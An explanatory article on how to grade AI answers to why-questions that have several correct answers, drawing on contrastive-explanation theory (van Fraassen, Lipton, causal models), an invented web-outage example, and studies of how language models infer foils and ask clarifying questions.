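# Grading AI explanations when a why-question has several correct answers

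## Why one question can have several correct answers

A why-question asks for an explanation, such as why a war began, why a website went down, or why a program rejected a loan application. People now often ask AI systems such questions. Grading the answers is easy when a question has one right answer, as "What is the capital of Peru?" does. But many why-questions have several, because almost any event has more than one cause and different people want to know about different ones. Two AI systems can therefore give different answers that are both correct, and two graders can disagree about an answer without either making a mistake.

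The standard example is a reply by the American bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered, "because that's where the money is." The psychologists Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out that Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, whereas the person asking wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. His reply is true, but it answers a different question from the one the person meant.

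Sutton may never have said the line, at least in that setting. O'Toole (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, found it in a *Saturday Evening Post* article from January 1951, and in a 1976 book Sutton credited it to "some enterprising reporter." His own answer in that book was "Because I enjoyed it," which addresses why he robbed banks at all. O'Toole also found a March 1952 newspaper interview in which the line is a sensible answer to why he robbed banks instead of stealing jewels. Sutton had been stealing jewels from society women, but the jewels had become hard to sell, so he went back to banks, because that's where the money is.

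### What the words of a why-question leave out

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen discusses a similar case, which he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson: "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "apple," the question may be why Adam ate that rather than some other fruit in the garden. If the stress is on "eat," it may be why he ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve. If the stress is on "Adam," it is why he ate it and not somebody else. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the question about eating but a bad answer to the question about the apple, since a hungry man could have eaten a pear. It answers the question about Adam only if the others weren't hungry too.

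The *fact* is the event or state that a why-question asks about, here that Adam ate the apple. The *foil* is the alternative that the asker compares with the fact, the Q in "why P rather than Q?" The *contrast class* is the set of foils against which someone wants the fact explained, for instance all the other fruit. These definitions roughly follow Gijsbers (2011), *Explanation and determination*. Van Fraassen also includes the fact itself in the contrast class, but the difference doesn't matter here. When there is no narrower contrast, Gijsbers reads "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" Usually the asker has a narrower contrast in mind and leaves the listener to infer it from the context.

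The foil isn't the only thing that context supplies. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), an extract from the same book, van Fraassen identifies a why-question with three things, which he writes as a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the *topic*, the proposition the asker assumes is true (the fact, in the vocabulary above). X is the contrast class. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. His example of a difference in R is a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The father probably wants an answer like "Because we are expecting company." "Because the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb" would be a cheeky reply, unless the two of them are rewiring the house and the father is worried about a short circuit. The foil can be that the light is off in both cases, but the father wants a purpose in the first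 and a mechanism in the second.

On this account, a person who answers "because A" is committed to saying that P is true, that the alternatives in X are not, that A is true, and that A is the sort of reason the asker wanted. If Adam never ate the apple, the right response is to correct the question. A question can also have an answer for one contrast class and none for another. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a late complication of syphilis that only some patients develop. If she is comparing him with her other sons, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if the conversation has just established that everyone in his country club has a history of untreated syphilis, and she asks why he got paresis and the other members didn't, van Fraassen says there is no answer.

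Van Fraassen also separates how likely an answer is to be true from how far it favors the fact over its foils. He calls these independent questions and doubts the value of combining everything into a single number. He says he is less confident in this part of his theory than in his analysis of the questions themselves, and he has no exact formula for "favoring." The separation still seems right, and it matters for grading because a single mark of "right" or "wrong" merges the two judgments.

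### What counts as a cause

Under the usual test for causation, the but-for test, C was a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who comes back from sunny Rome with a tan. She would not have tanned if she had not been in Rome, so being there was a cause. The test also rules out true statements that explain nothing. In an old example that the paper takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills fail the test because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

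The but-for test fails under overdetermination, where two causes were each enough to produce the effect. If Alice went to both Rome and a tanning salon, she would still have tanned had she skipped just one of them, so neither passes the test, although both contributed.

A *true cause* is something that happened and contributed to the fact, whatever the foil. An event usually has many. Van Fraassen quotes the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson on a death in a road accident. A physician attributes the death to multiple hemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right. Van Fraassen says that in a sense such answers cannot be combined. The planner holds the bad brakes fixed and considers what would have happened with a clear view of the road, while the carriage-builder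 holds the shrubbery fixed and considers better brakes. An accident report can list all the causes, but a reader can't tell from the list which of these what-ifs the person asking had in mind.

### An outage with three causes

Hanson's case gives little detail, so here is an invented one that is fully specified. A company's web service failed on Tuesday. A new configuration had cut its capacity, traffic rose that day, and no standby server took over. Each of these was necessary for the failure, because the service would have stayed up without it. All three therefore pass the but-for test and are true causes.

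Now add three cases in which nothing failed.

| Case | Configuration | Traffic | Standby server | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The service on Tuesday | New | High | No | Failed |
| The service on Monday | New | Low | No | Stayed up |
| The same service in another region | Old | High | No | Stayed up |
| The payments service | New | High | Yes | Stayed up |

Each of the cases that stayed up differs from the failure in one column. An engineer who saw the service run normally on Monday and asks "Why did it fail?" needs to hear about the traffic. A colleague who looks after the other region, where traffic was also high, needs to hear about the configuration. Someone on the payments team, which had both the new configuration and high traffic, needs to hear about the missing standby. All three could ask the question in the same words. The answer "the new configuration cut capacity"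 is true, but it doesn't tell the first engineer what changed after Monday, because the new configuration was already in place then.

A *relevant cause* is a true cause that accounts for the difference between the fact and the intended foil. For each of the three askers, one true cause is relevant and two are not.

The philosopher Lipton gives a similar real-world example in *Making a Difference*. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it won't explain why India had a famine when another country with a drought did not. The explanation for that may be that India's government had failed to build up food reserves. Lipton concedes that in real life a fact and its foil seldom have only one causal difference, so the outage table is simpler than any actual incident would be.

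Adam could not both eat the apple and hand it back untouched, but in these comparisons both things could have happened. The service could have failed on Monday as well as on Tuesday. Gijsbers argues that a question of this second sort is really a request for two explanations, which apply the same generalization to two parallel cases. Here the generalization is that a service fails when traffic exceeds its capacity and no standby takes over. It has to explain both the failure on Tuesday and the lack of one on Monday. So before a grader can mark "because traffic rose", someone has to check what conditions were like on Monday as well as on Tuesday.

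People who study accidents tend to dislike the search for a single cause. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, writes that catastrophes happen when small failures combine, each of them necessary and only the combination sufficient. The web version calls it "fundamentally wrong" to blame an accident on a "root cause," because no cause is enough by itself. The invented outage works the same way, so this seems correct about the bare question "Why did the service fail?", to which all three causes are equally good answers. But a comparison can single one out. If the comparison is with Monday, the rise in traffic is the answer, even though the other two causes also played a part.

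### What a grader has to work with

The outage questions are about the world, but people also ask AI systems about the systems' own output. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes a hypothetical program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labeled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six.

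Here too, the correct answer depends on the foil, which for "Why fly?" is the animal the user expected instead. In Miller's simplified table of features, a fly differs from a beetle only in having five eyes instead of two, but it differs from a bee in having no stinger and two wings instead of four. When the user in Miller's dialogue asks why the program didn't pick "octopus," which also has eight legs, the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods, which has nothing to do with the picture.

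An explanation of a model's own output is true only if it correctly describes why the model produced that output. If a program labels a picture "spider", one explanation is that the animal has eight legs. Spiders do have eight legs, but the program may have relied on a web in the background instead. In that case the explanation is false, even though what it says about spiders is correct.

A *grader* is a person or a model that marks explanations, and a *judge model* is a language model used as a grader. Graders often work from an *answer key*, a stored list of the answers that count as correct for each question. The list may have only one entry, as in WikiWhy, an older set of why-questions drawn from Wikipedia. WikiWhy's answer to why thousands of people evacuated from northeastern China is the flooding that a typhoon had triggered. A system that answered that the authorities had ordered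 people to leave might well be right too, but its answer would not match the key.

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) presents a dataset of 15,000 why-questions, each with one or more correct answers. One question asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea, and the key lists three reasons: An is not a South Korean citizen, An was born in 2003 and Choi became president in 1979, and Choi did not come to office through a public election. Unlike the causes of the outage, which were all necessary and not enough alone, any one of these reasons would be enough, so none of them passes the but-for test. A grader who applied that test strictly would reject all three correct answers.

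Asking a model the same question several times and trusting the most common answer is not a reliable substitute for an answer key when several answers are correct, because the correct answers can split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) contains a small example. The task uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The model has to name a set of variables such that, once their values are known, two other variables carry no information about each other. Several different sets qualify. Of the six answers shown, three were correct and all three were different, while one incorrect answer appeared twice and won the vote. A single example doesn't establish how often this happens. In that task a program can check each set against the graph and accept all the valid ones, but there is usually no such program for a question like "Why did the service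 fail?"

Suppose the engineer with Monday in mind asks three AI systems the question. The first answers that traffic rose, the second that the new configuration had cut capacity, and the third that hackers had broken in, which never happened. A grader who knows about Monday marks the first answer right and the other two wrong. The marks don't show that the third answer is false, while the second is true but answers a different question. A second grader, who took the question to be about the other region, would mark the second answer right and the first wrong, even if the two graders agreed on every fact about the outage.

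## Stating which comparison the question intends

To avoid that kind of disagreement, a grader can write down the foil before reading any answers. For the engineer's question, the note might read "Fact: the service failed on Tuesday. Foil: it stayed up on Monday." The order matters because almost any true cause is the right answer to some comparison. A grader who first reads "the new configuration cut capacity" can easily decide that the engineer meant a comparison with the other region. If two graders each write a note, they can also find out before marking that they understood the question differently.

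The note only has to be exact enough to settle the answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a paper on ambiguous questions in general, proposes treating two clarifications as equivalent when they lead to the same answer. The same rule works for foils. If Sunday and Monday were alike, both with the new configuration and low traffic, then "rather than on Sunday" and "rather than on Monday" lead to the same answer, and the grader doesn't have to choose between them.

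### Where foils come from

Sometimes the asker states the foil with "rather than," "instead of" or a clause such as "when it was fine on Monday." In speech, the asker can also signal it by stressing a word, as with Adam and the apple. Typed questions and most transcripts don't show stress, so a grader who has a recording should listen to it.

Otherwise the grader has to rely on context: who is asking, what they are responsible for and what came up just before. An engineer who has just looked at Monday's logs is probably comparing Tuesday with Monday. The asker's expectations can also help, because people often ask why something happened when it surprised them, and the foil is then likely to be what they expected instead.

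Listing the kinds of contrast a question allows also helps, since it's easy to overlook one. The table lists them for "Why did Sally open the window?", a question from Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment. Some of the foils are invented.

| Contrast | A possible foil | What the answer has to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Frank opened it | Why Sally was the one who did it |
| Action | Sally turned on the air conditioning | Why she chose this way of cooling the room |
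| Object | Sally opened the door | Why she picked the window |
| Time | Sally opened it an hour earlier | What changed during that hour |
| Norm | Sally kept it shut, as the building's rules require | Why she broke the rule |

The foil can also be that Sally did nothing, which is the kind of contrast Willie Sutton's questioner had in mind. Norm contrasts are easy to miss because the foil may be something nobody expected. A manager who asks why a report is late may be comparing it with an on-time report, even if this team has never delivered one.

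### How people infer an unstated foil

Besch and Gerstenberg tested which clue best predicts the foil that people infer. They recruited 200 adults in the United States and wrote 15 short stories, three versions of each of five scenarios. Every participant read all 15 and did one of four tasks, choosing among three options for each story.

| Task | Participants | Question | Correlation with foil choices |
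| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foil selection | 51 | What did the questioner mean? | – |
| Prior expectation | 49 | What could happen next? | .58 |
| Closeness | 48 | What is closest to what happened? | .62 |
| Hindsight expectation | 52 | What could have happened instead? | .82 |

The correlations compare percentages across the 45 options (three for each vignette). If many people in the hindsight group thought Sally could have turned on the air conditioning instead, many in the foil group tended to think the questioner meant "rather than turning on the air conditioning." Hindsight expectation by itself accounted for 67% of the variance in foil choices, compared with 33% for prior expectation and 37% for closeness.

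Besch and Gerstenberg explain the gap between hindsight and prior expectation with a version of the story in which Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would cool the room but the window would not. Before the outcome, a reader might well expect Frank to do something. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader may infer that she was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favor. The obvious alternative is then for Sally to have turned on the air conditioning. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it separately. For a grader, it suggests asking "what could have happened instead?" rather than "what would I have predicted?"

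The three predictors overlap a lot (prior and hindsight expectation correlate at .86), so the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects. But hindsight expectation was also the best predictor in a second analysis, which used participants' individual choices rather than percentages. In that analysis, prior expectation did worse than treating the three options as equally likely.

The main limit for grading is that the stories had no real questioner, so the experiment measured what readers think a questioner means and can't show whether they are right. The instructions also told participants to assume that the questioner knew the same things they did, which isn't true of the three colleagues in the outage example. The hindsight question is also close to a direct request for the foil, so a high correlation is not very surprising.

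The authors mention further limits. They used only a few scenarios and supplied the foils ready-made, and their written questions lacked spoken emphasis. All the questions were about something a person did, so the results may not apply to questions like "Why is the sun yellow?"

### How language models did on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the vignettes to four language models, sampling 50 answers from each model for each vignette and task.

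| Model | Vignettes where it matched the most common human foil | Cross-entropy with human choices (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 2.63 |
| Half of the participants, compared with the other half | – | 0.86 |

Random guessing would match about 5 of 15. Cross-entropy measures how badly one set of choices predicts another, accounting for how the choices are spread over the options. The last row is the human split-half baseline, which shows how well people predict other people.

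A model that chose the three options equally often would score about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), whatever the humans chose. So all four models did worse on this measure than random guessing, although two of them usually found the most popular foil. The models probably scored badly because they gave the same option almost every time, which makes the score much worse when people are divided. That would be a weakness in practice, because a model that always picks one foil gives no sign that the asker might have meant another.

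The models' foil choices were also less closely related to their own judgments of what could have happened instead. Those judgments accounted for 37% of the variance in foil choices for GPT-5.2 and 31% for Llama, compared with 67% for people.

OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2, which dates from 2025. Nobody seems to have published results for them on these vignettes, so it's unclear how well current models infer foils. There is more recent evidence on whether models ask for clarification when a request is unclear.

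### Writing the foil into the question

There are four main ways to handle a foil that the asker has left out. Whoever sets the question can write it in, or the system can ask for it, state which foil its answer uses, or give answers for several foils.

The simplest way to state the comparison is to write it into the question: "Why did the service fail on Tuesday when it stayed up on Monday?" The systems and the graders then work from the same question. But the test no longer measures whether a system can infer the comparison, which real users often need it to do. A test meant to measure this can leave the comparison out, but the system then needs the same context that the graders used, such as the engineer's earlier message about Monday. Without that context, an answer may be marked wrong only because the system and the grader guessed different comparisons.

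Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied how stating the foil changes an explanation. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that Ann, whose office is another source of coffee, was out. The explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's has only two parts: it had its own card, and it preferred using that one. Everything else would have been the same with the colleague's card.

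Winikoff then tested these contrastive explanations on people, using stories about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 participants, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. Some participants got full explanations, some got contrastive ones and some got none. Everyone later compared the two kinds of explanation for six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

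Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. So the study shows no clear benefit from explaining for trust or confidence. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the explanations, since a person can trust a system more without understanding it better.

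In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive explanation covered only why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants may never have considered tossing, in which case the explanation answered a question they didn't have. Stating a foil helps when it is the one the asker has in mind, so Winikoff recommends letting users specify it.

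### Letting the system ask

A system that doesn't know the foil could ask, "Do you mean compared with Monday, or compared with the other region?", but language models often don't. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" (several films have an Annie). When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When told to answer the same questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. That instruction must have discouraged asking, and the models were old ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) attributes this sort of behavior partly to training that penalizes hedging and rewards a single confident interpretation.

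Newer models ask more often when they work as agents, but the rate varies widely between models. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 work sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's questions tended to offer specific alternatives, such as the fiscal or the calendar quarter, while Claude's were broader. Specific alternatives seem better for why-questions, because an asker who has never heard of a foil can still choose between Monday and the other region. Claude still did better overall in those sessions, though other differences between the models could explain that.

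How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on the software around the model, so a low rate doesn't reflect the model alone. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 computer tasks whose instructions had been made vague or incomplete. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. On average, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth.

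Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the questions would help if the agents got full answers. When the instructions left out the goal, the success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. When they left out a restriction, such as which data the agent may not access, it would rise only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked. A missing goal is obvious, but instructions can look complete without a needed restriction. A bare why-question also looks complete, so models may be particularly unlikely to ask about its foil.

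Asking a clarifying question can also affect how people judge the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted more of the responses that broke one of their stated requirements (52% against 39%) and more of the correct ones (76% against 61%), so they had become less critical in general. The study didn't use why-questions, but its result is a reason to have someone outside the conversation grade the answers.

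### Naming the foil, or answering several

A system can also guess the foil and state its guess in the answer, as in "Compared with Monday, traffic was higher." This adds a few words, but an asker who had the other region in mind can see at once that the answer uses a different comparison. A grader can check the claim about traffic and the choice of comparison separately.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations with explicit comparisons on 628 people who had to recommend exercises for fictional characters. For one character, the system said that many people would choose resistance training, then explained why Pilates was better. It took the expected choice from a model of what people usually choose. Participants who saw these explanations learned more about the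 task than those who saw ordinary explanations of the system's choice.

They learned about as much as participants who chose first and then saw the system's suggestion compared with their choice. A randomly chosen foil seemed to work less well than a predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Predicting the foil may therefore be good enough when most people have the same alternative in mind. It would work badly for the outage, where any one prediction suits only one of the three colleagues.

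A response that hedges vaguely still needs to name the foil. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 model responses to questions about ambiguous social situations, such as what someone meant by a text message. Only 9 kept the ambiguity open. Some of the others used cautious language but still led the user to a single conclusion.

The remaining option is to answer several foils, for example by citing traffic if the comparison is with Monday and the configuration if it is with the other region. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to reply this way, pairing each interpretation of a question with its own answer. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the model gave 78% of the valid answers, and it gave all of them for 61% of the questions. In 90% of their judgments on a sample, human reviewers said the interpretation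 fit its answer.

The model also gave unnecessary answers. When a question had only one correct answer, just 41% of the answers the model gave matched it. A grader using this format has to decide beforehand whether to deduct marks for unnecessary comparisons. Saparina and Lapata also found that their model's answers were closer to the correct ones than those of an earlier system that asks clarifying questions (83.0 against 75.1 on a similarity scale). But the two systems were built on different base models, so this doesn't show that listing answers works better than asking for clarification.

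It is important to label each answer with the comparison it addresses. When the foil is unstated, Winikoff's agents give every reason that is relevant to at least one possible foil, but they don't say which reason goes with which foil, so the asker gets an unsorted list, like the accident report. Labels can't fix gaps in a system's knowledge, though. *What Is a Clarification?* points out that one model may know both films that a question could be about while another knows only one. Similarly, a system that doesn't know about the payments service can't offer that comparison.

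### Choosing between the policies

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give a formula for choosing between guessing, asking and listing several answers. It scores a conversation as

reward = accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for asking a question, and β is the penalty for each word. Suppose a system knows all three causes of the outage but thinks the three foils are equally likely. If it guesses, its expected accuracy is about 33. If it asks and gets a clear reply, its accuracy is 100, so asking beats guessing if α is below 67. Listing all three answers also brings accuracy to 100. If that adds 30 words, listing beats guessing when β is below about 2.2. If α is 20, listing beats asking when β is below two thirds of a point. Long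 answers are more annoying on a voice assistant than on a large screen, so the same system might ask on a voice assistant and list on a large screen.

Berant and colleagues found that models adjusted to these costs after training, but not when the costs were only stated in the prompt. The formula leaves out some important factors, such as the drop in checking that Zheng and colleagues observed. It is also about helping users, and a grader has somewhat different priorities. For testing whether explanations are correct, writing the foil into the question seems clearly best, since it adds only one clause and removes a source of disagreement. When questions come from real users and can't be rewritten, requiring systems to name the foil is probably the next best option. It works even if the system never asks which foil the user meant, and it shows the grader which question the system was answering.

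Fixing on one comparison can make people miss other patterns that predict an outcome. Someone who explains why Alex, as opposed to somebody else, ate the cake will look for differences between people and not between foods. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020) had 340 adults look for predictive patterns. The best predictions required noticing more than one kind of pattern, and people who committed to a single contrast were worse at discovering the others. This hardly matters when marking an answer to the engineer's question, because the engineer asked about Monday. It matters more when a team wants to learn everything that contributed to an outage. In that case, a grader who fixes Monday as the only foil would give no credit for finding the missing standby, so it's better to record several foils and grade an answer to each.

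## Testing whether a cited cause answers the question

Once a grader has fixed the foil, they can check whether the cause cited in an answer is true and whether it would account for the difference between the fact and the foil. An answer can pass either check and fail the other. When the engineer is comparing Tuesday with Monday, "The new configuration had cut capacity" is true but doesn't account for the difference. "Hackers broke in" is false, but an attack on Tuesday and none on Monday would explain why only Tuesday went badly. A grader who combines the two checks may prefer the false answer because it fits the question better.

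### Lipton's difference condition

The best-known version of the second check is Lipton's *difference condition*. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" must name a causal difference between P and not-Q, meaning a cause of P that has no "corresponding event" in the history of not-Q. Q is something that didn't happen, which for the engineer is a failure on Monday. Not-Q is then Monday's normal service, recorded in the grader's note as "it stayed up on Monday."

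Lipton applies the idea to Smith, who developed paresis, and Jones, who did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones got paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain the difference, although it is still a cause of his paresis. The answer "Smith had syphilis" is true in both versions, so a grader also needs to know whether Jones had syphilis to run the second check.

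The condition also works when the fact and the foil exclude each other. Gijsbers quotes Lipton's example of going to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when he could have seen *Candide*. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*. Being in the mood for a philosophical play does not explain the choice, because both plays are philosophical.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a similar test, but it accepts too many causes. It requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Monash's invitation passes the test because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to be somewhere with good friends fails because he had good friends in both places. Both results seem right, but Lipton points out that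 if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass the test without explaining his choice.

The two tests also give different results for the outage. Lewis's test accepts "traffic rose" as an answer to the colleague who looks after the other region, because high traffic in this region would not have caused a failure in that one. Lipton's condition rejects it because the other region also had high traffic.

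Lipton admits that his condition is incomplete, because he has no general rule for which event is the "corresponding" one. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that absence has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. In practice, the corresponding event is usually obvious.

Causes that are themselves absences raise a related problem. The missing standby contributed to the outage, but so, in a sense, did the absence of an engineer who happened to be watching and added capacity in time. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, ask why explanations mention only some of the indefinitely many absences, and argue that a small amendment to Lipton's condition gives the answer. The contrast with the payments service helps because that service also had no watchful engineer but did have a standby, so only the missing standby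 marks a difference.

### The same test as an equation

A structural causal model makes the second check more exact. It describes a situation with variables, and it has an equation for each variable that depends on others. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define what it takes for one event to cause another. The outage needs four variables, each with the value 0 or 1:

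- C is 1 if the service has the new configuration and 0 if it has the old one.
- T is 1 if traffic is high and 0 if it is low.
- S is 1 if a standby server is ready to take over and 0 if not.
- F is 1 if the service fails and 0 if it stays up.

The equation for F is

F = C × T × (1 − S)

The right-hand side is 1 only if the configuration is new, traffic is high and there is no standby. On Tuesday C = 1, T = 1 and S = 0, so F = 1. The intervention T ← 0 makes traffic low and leaves the configuration and the standby as they were. F then becomes 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The interventions C ← 0 and S ← 1 also bring F to 0, so all three causes pass the but-for test.

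For the difference test, let X be the variable that an answer cites. Let x be its value in the case where the fact occurred, and x′ its value in the comparison case. The cited cause is relevant if

1. x and x′ are different, and
2. the intervention X ← x′ in the first case would have produced the outcome of the comparison case.

On Monday C = 1, T = 0 and S = 0. C and S have the same values as on Tuesday, so the configuration and the missing standby fail condition 1. T differs, and T ← 0 would have kept the service up on Tuesday, so traffic passes both conditions. Condition 2 excludes differences that had no effect. For example, if the company's status page had a new logo on Tuesday, putting the old one back would not have kept the service up.

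Testing one variable at a time can go wrong when the effect is overdetermined. Suppose a disk failure on Tuesday would have brought the service down even with low traffic, and Monday had neither the disk failure nor the high traffic. Then T ← 0 leaves the service down, and so does repairing the disk without reducing traffic. Each difference fails condition 2 on its own, but changing both gives Monday's result. A grader should therefore try the differences in combination before rejecting them all. Halpern and Pearl treat overdetermined causes similarly, by allowing the but-for test to be run with other variables changed, subject to some restrictions. For example, setting Alice's visit to the tanning salon to "no" makes her tan depend on Rome again.

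A grader can also use a model to test foils for which there is no second actual case, which Lipton finds awkward for his own condition. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no other thermometer to compare it with. In a model, the grader can lower the temperature and see what the mercury does. But the grader can test only the foils that the model has variables for. A model of temperature and mercury can't be used to explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass, because it assumes that the glass holds.

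When the question is just "Why did the service fail rather than stay up?", the model allows three ways for it to have stayed up and gives no reason to choose among them. Lipton thinks people ask contrastive questions largely because an outcome could have been different in so many ways that it's hard to say what would have been different earlier. A comparison with Monday solves this problem by holding fixed everything that Monday and Tuesday had in common, including things the engineer doesn't know about. Lipton's example is a car belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also things the engine needs in order to run, and removing one might stop the car altogether. Asking why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* directs the answer to the fault.

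All of this depends on having the right equation. The equation is given in the invented outage, but in a real one somebody has to work it out from logs and experiments. If the equation is wrong, the grader's verdicts can be wrong even if they look exact.

### Five answers to the outage question

The table shows how five answers to "Why did the service fail on Tuesday?" do on both checks, assuming the data center had power in all four cases.

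| Answer | Did it happen? | Did it contribute? | Explains the difference from Monday? | From the other region? | From the payments service? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new configuration had cut capacity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Relevant to one foil only |
| Traffic rose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Relevant to one foil only |
| No standby server took over | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Relevant to one foil only |
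| The data center had power | Yes | No | No | No | No | True but irrelevant to every foil |
| Hackers broke in | No | No | – | – | – | False |

If the foil is Monday, four of the five answers are wrong, but for different reasons. The configuration and standby answers cite real causes of the failure, but those causes were also present on Monday. The answer about power is true but doesn't cite a cause, since without power the service would have been down anyway.

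The grader doesn't have to decide whether power was a cause of the failure. Someone might argue that it was, because a service has to be running before traffic can overload it. But every service in the table that stayed up also had power, so power can't explain why this one failed. Similarly, oxygen is a cause of a fire, as Lipton notes, but normally only the spark explains it, because places that aren't on fire usually have oxygen too.

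Real answers often cite more than one cause. Suppose a system tells the engineer, "Traffic rose, and the service was on the new configuration." The second half is true but irrelevant to the comparison with Monday, so a grader must decide whether it spoils the answer.

Gijsbers argues that an explanation contains a contrast of its own, so its full form is "A rather than B, because C rather than D." On his view, an irrelevant detail ruins an explanation only if it suggests a contrast that makes no difference. For example, "The salt dissolved because it had a dissolving spell cast on it" is a bad explanation because it suggests that ordinary salt would not have dissolved. But suppose a sorcerer's apprentice wants a lump of silicon dioxide and takes hexed salt from the wrong jar. If he asks why the lump is dissolving, "Because it is hexed salt" is a good answer, because the contrast is now with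 silicon dioxide.

A grader can apply this to the engineer's answer. "Traffic rose, and the service was on the new configuration" could mean that the configuration had changed since Monday, which is false. "Traffic rose above what the new configuration could handle" mentions the configuration only to describe the conditions under which traffic mattered. Under the theory, the detail is harmless in the second answer, but harmful in the first if a reader would take it as a change. The problem is easier to see when the grader writes out the "rather than" for each cited cause. Traffic was high rather than low, but the configuration had not changed since Monday, so it has no contrast to write out.

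### Whether a contrastive question is really two questions

Philosophers disagree about what "why P rather than Q?" means. Dennis Temple and John Carroll, according to Gijsbers, think it just combines "why P?" and "why not Q?", so a full answer must answer both. Gijsbers calls this the conjunctive theory. Lipton rejects it because he thinks a contrast is sometimes easier to explain than the fact alone. For example, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out.

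Carroll replies that the preference for contemporary plays does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept, because a preference only ranks the options. Suppose someone hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. The preference still explains why this person went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. But a friend who knows the person hates contemporary plays and asks "Why did you go to *Jumpers*?" would find the preference a bizarre answer.

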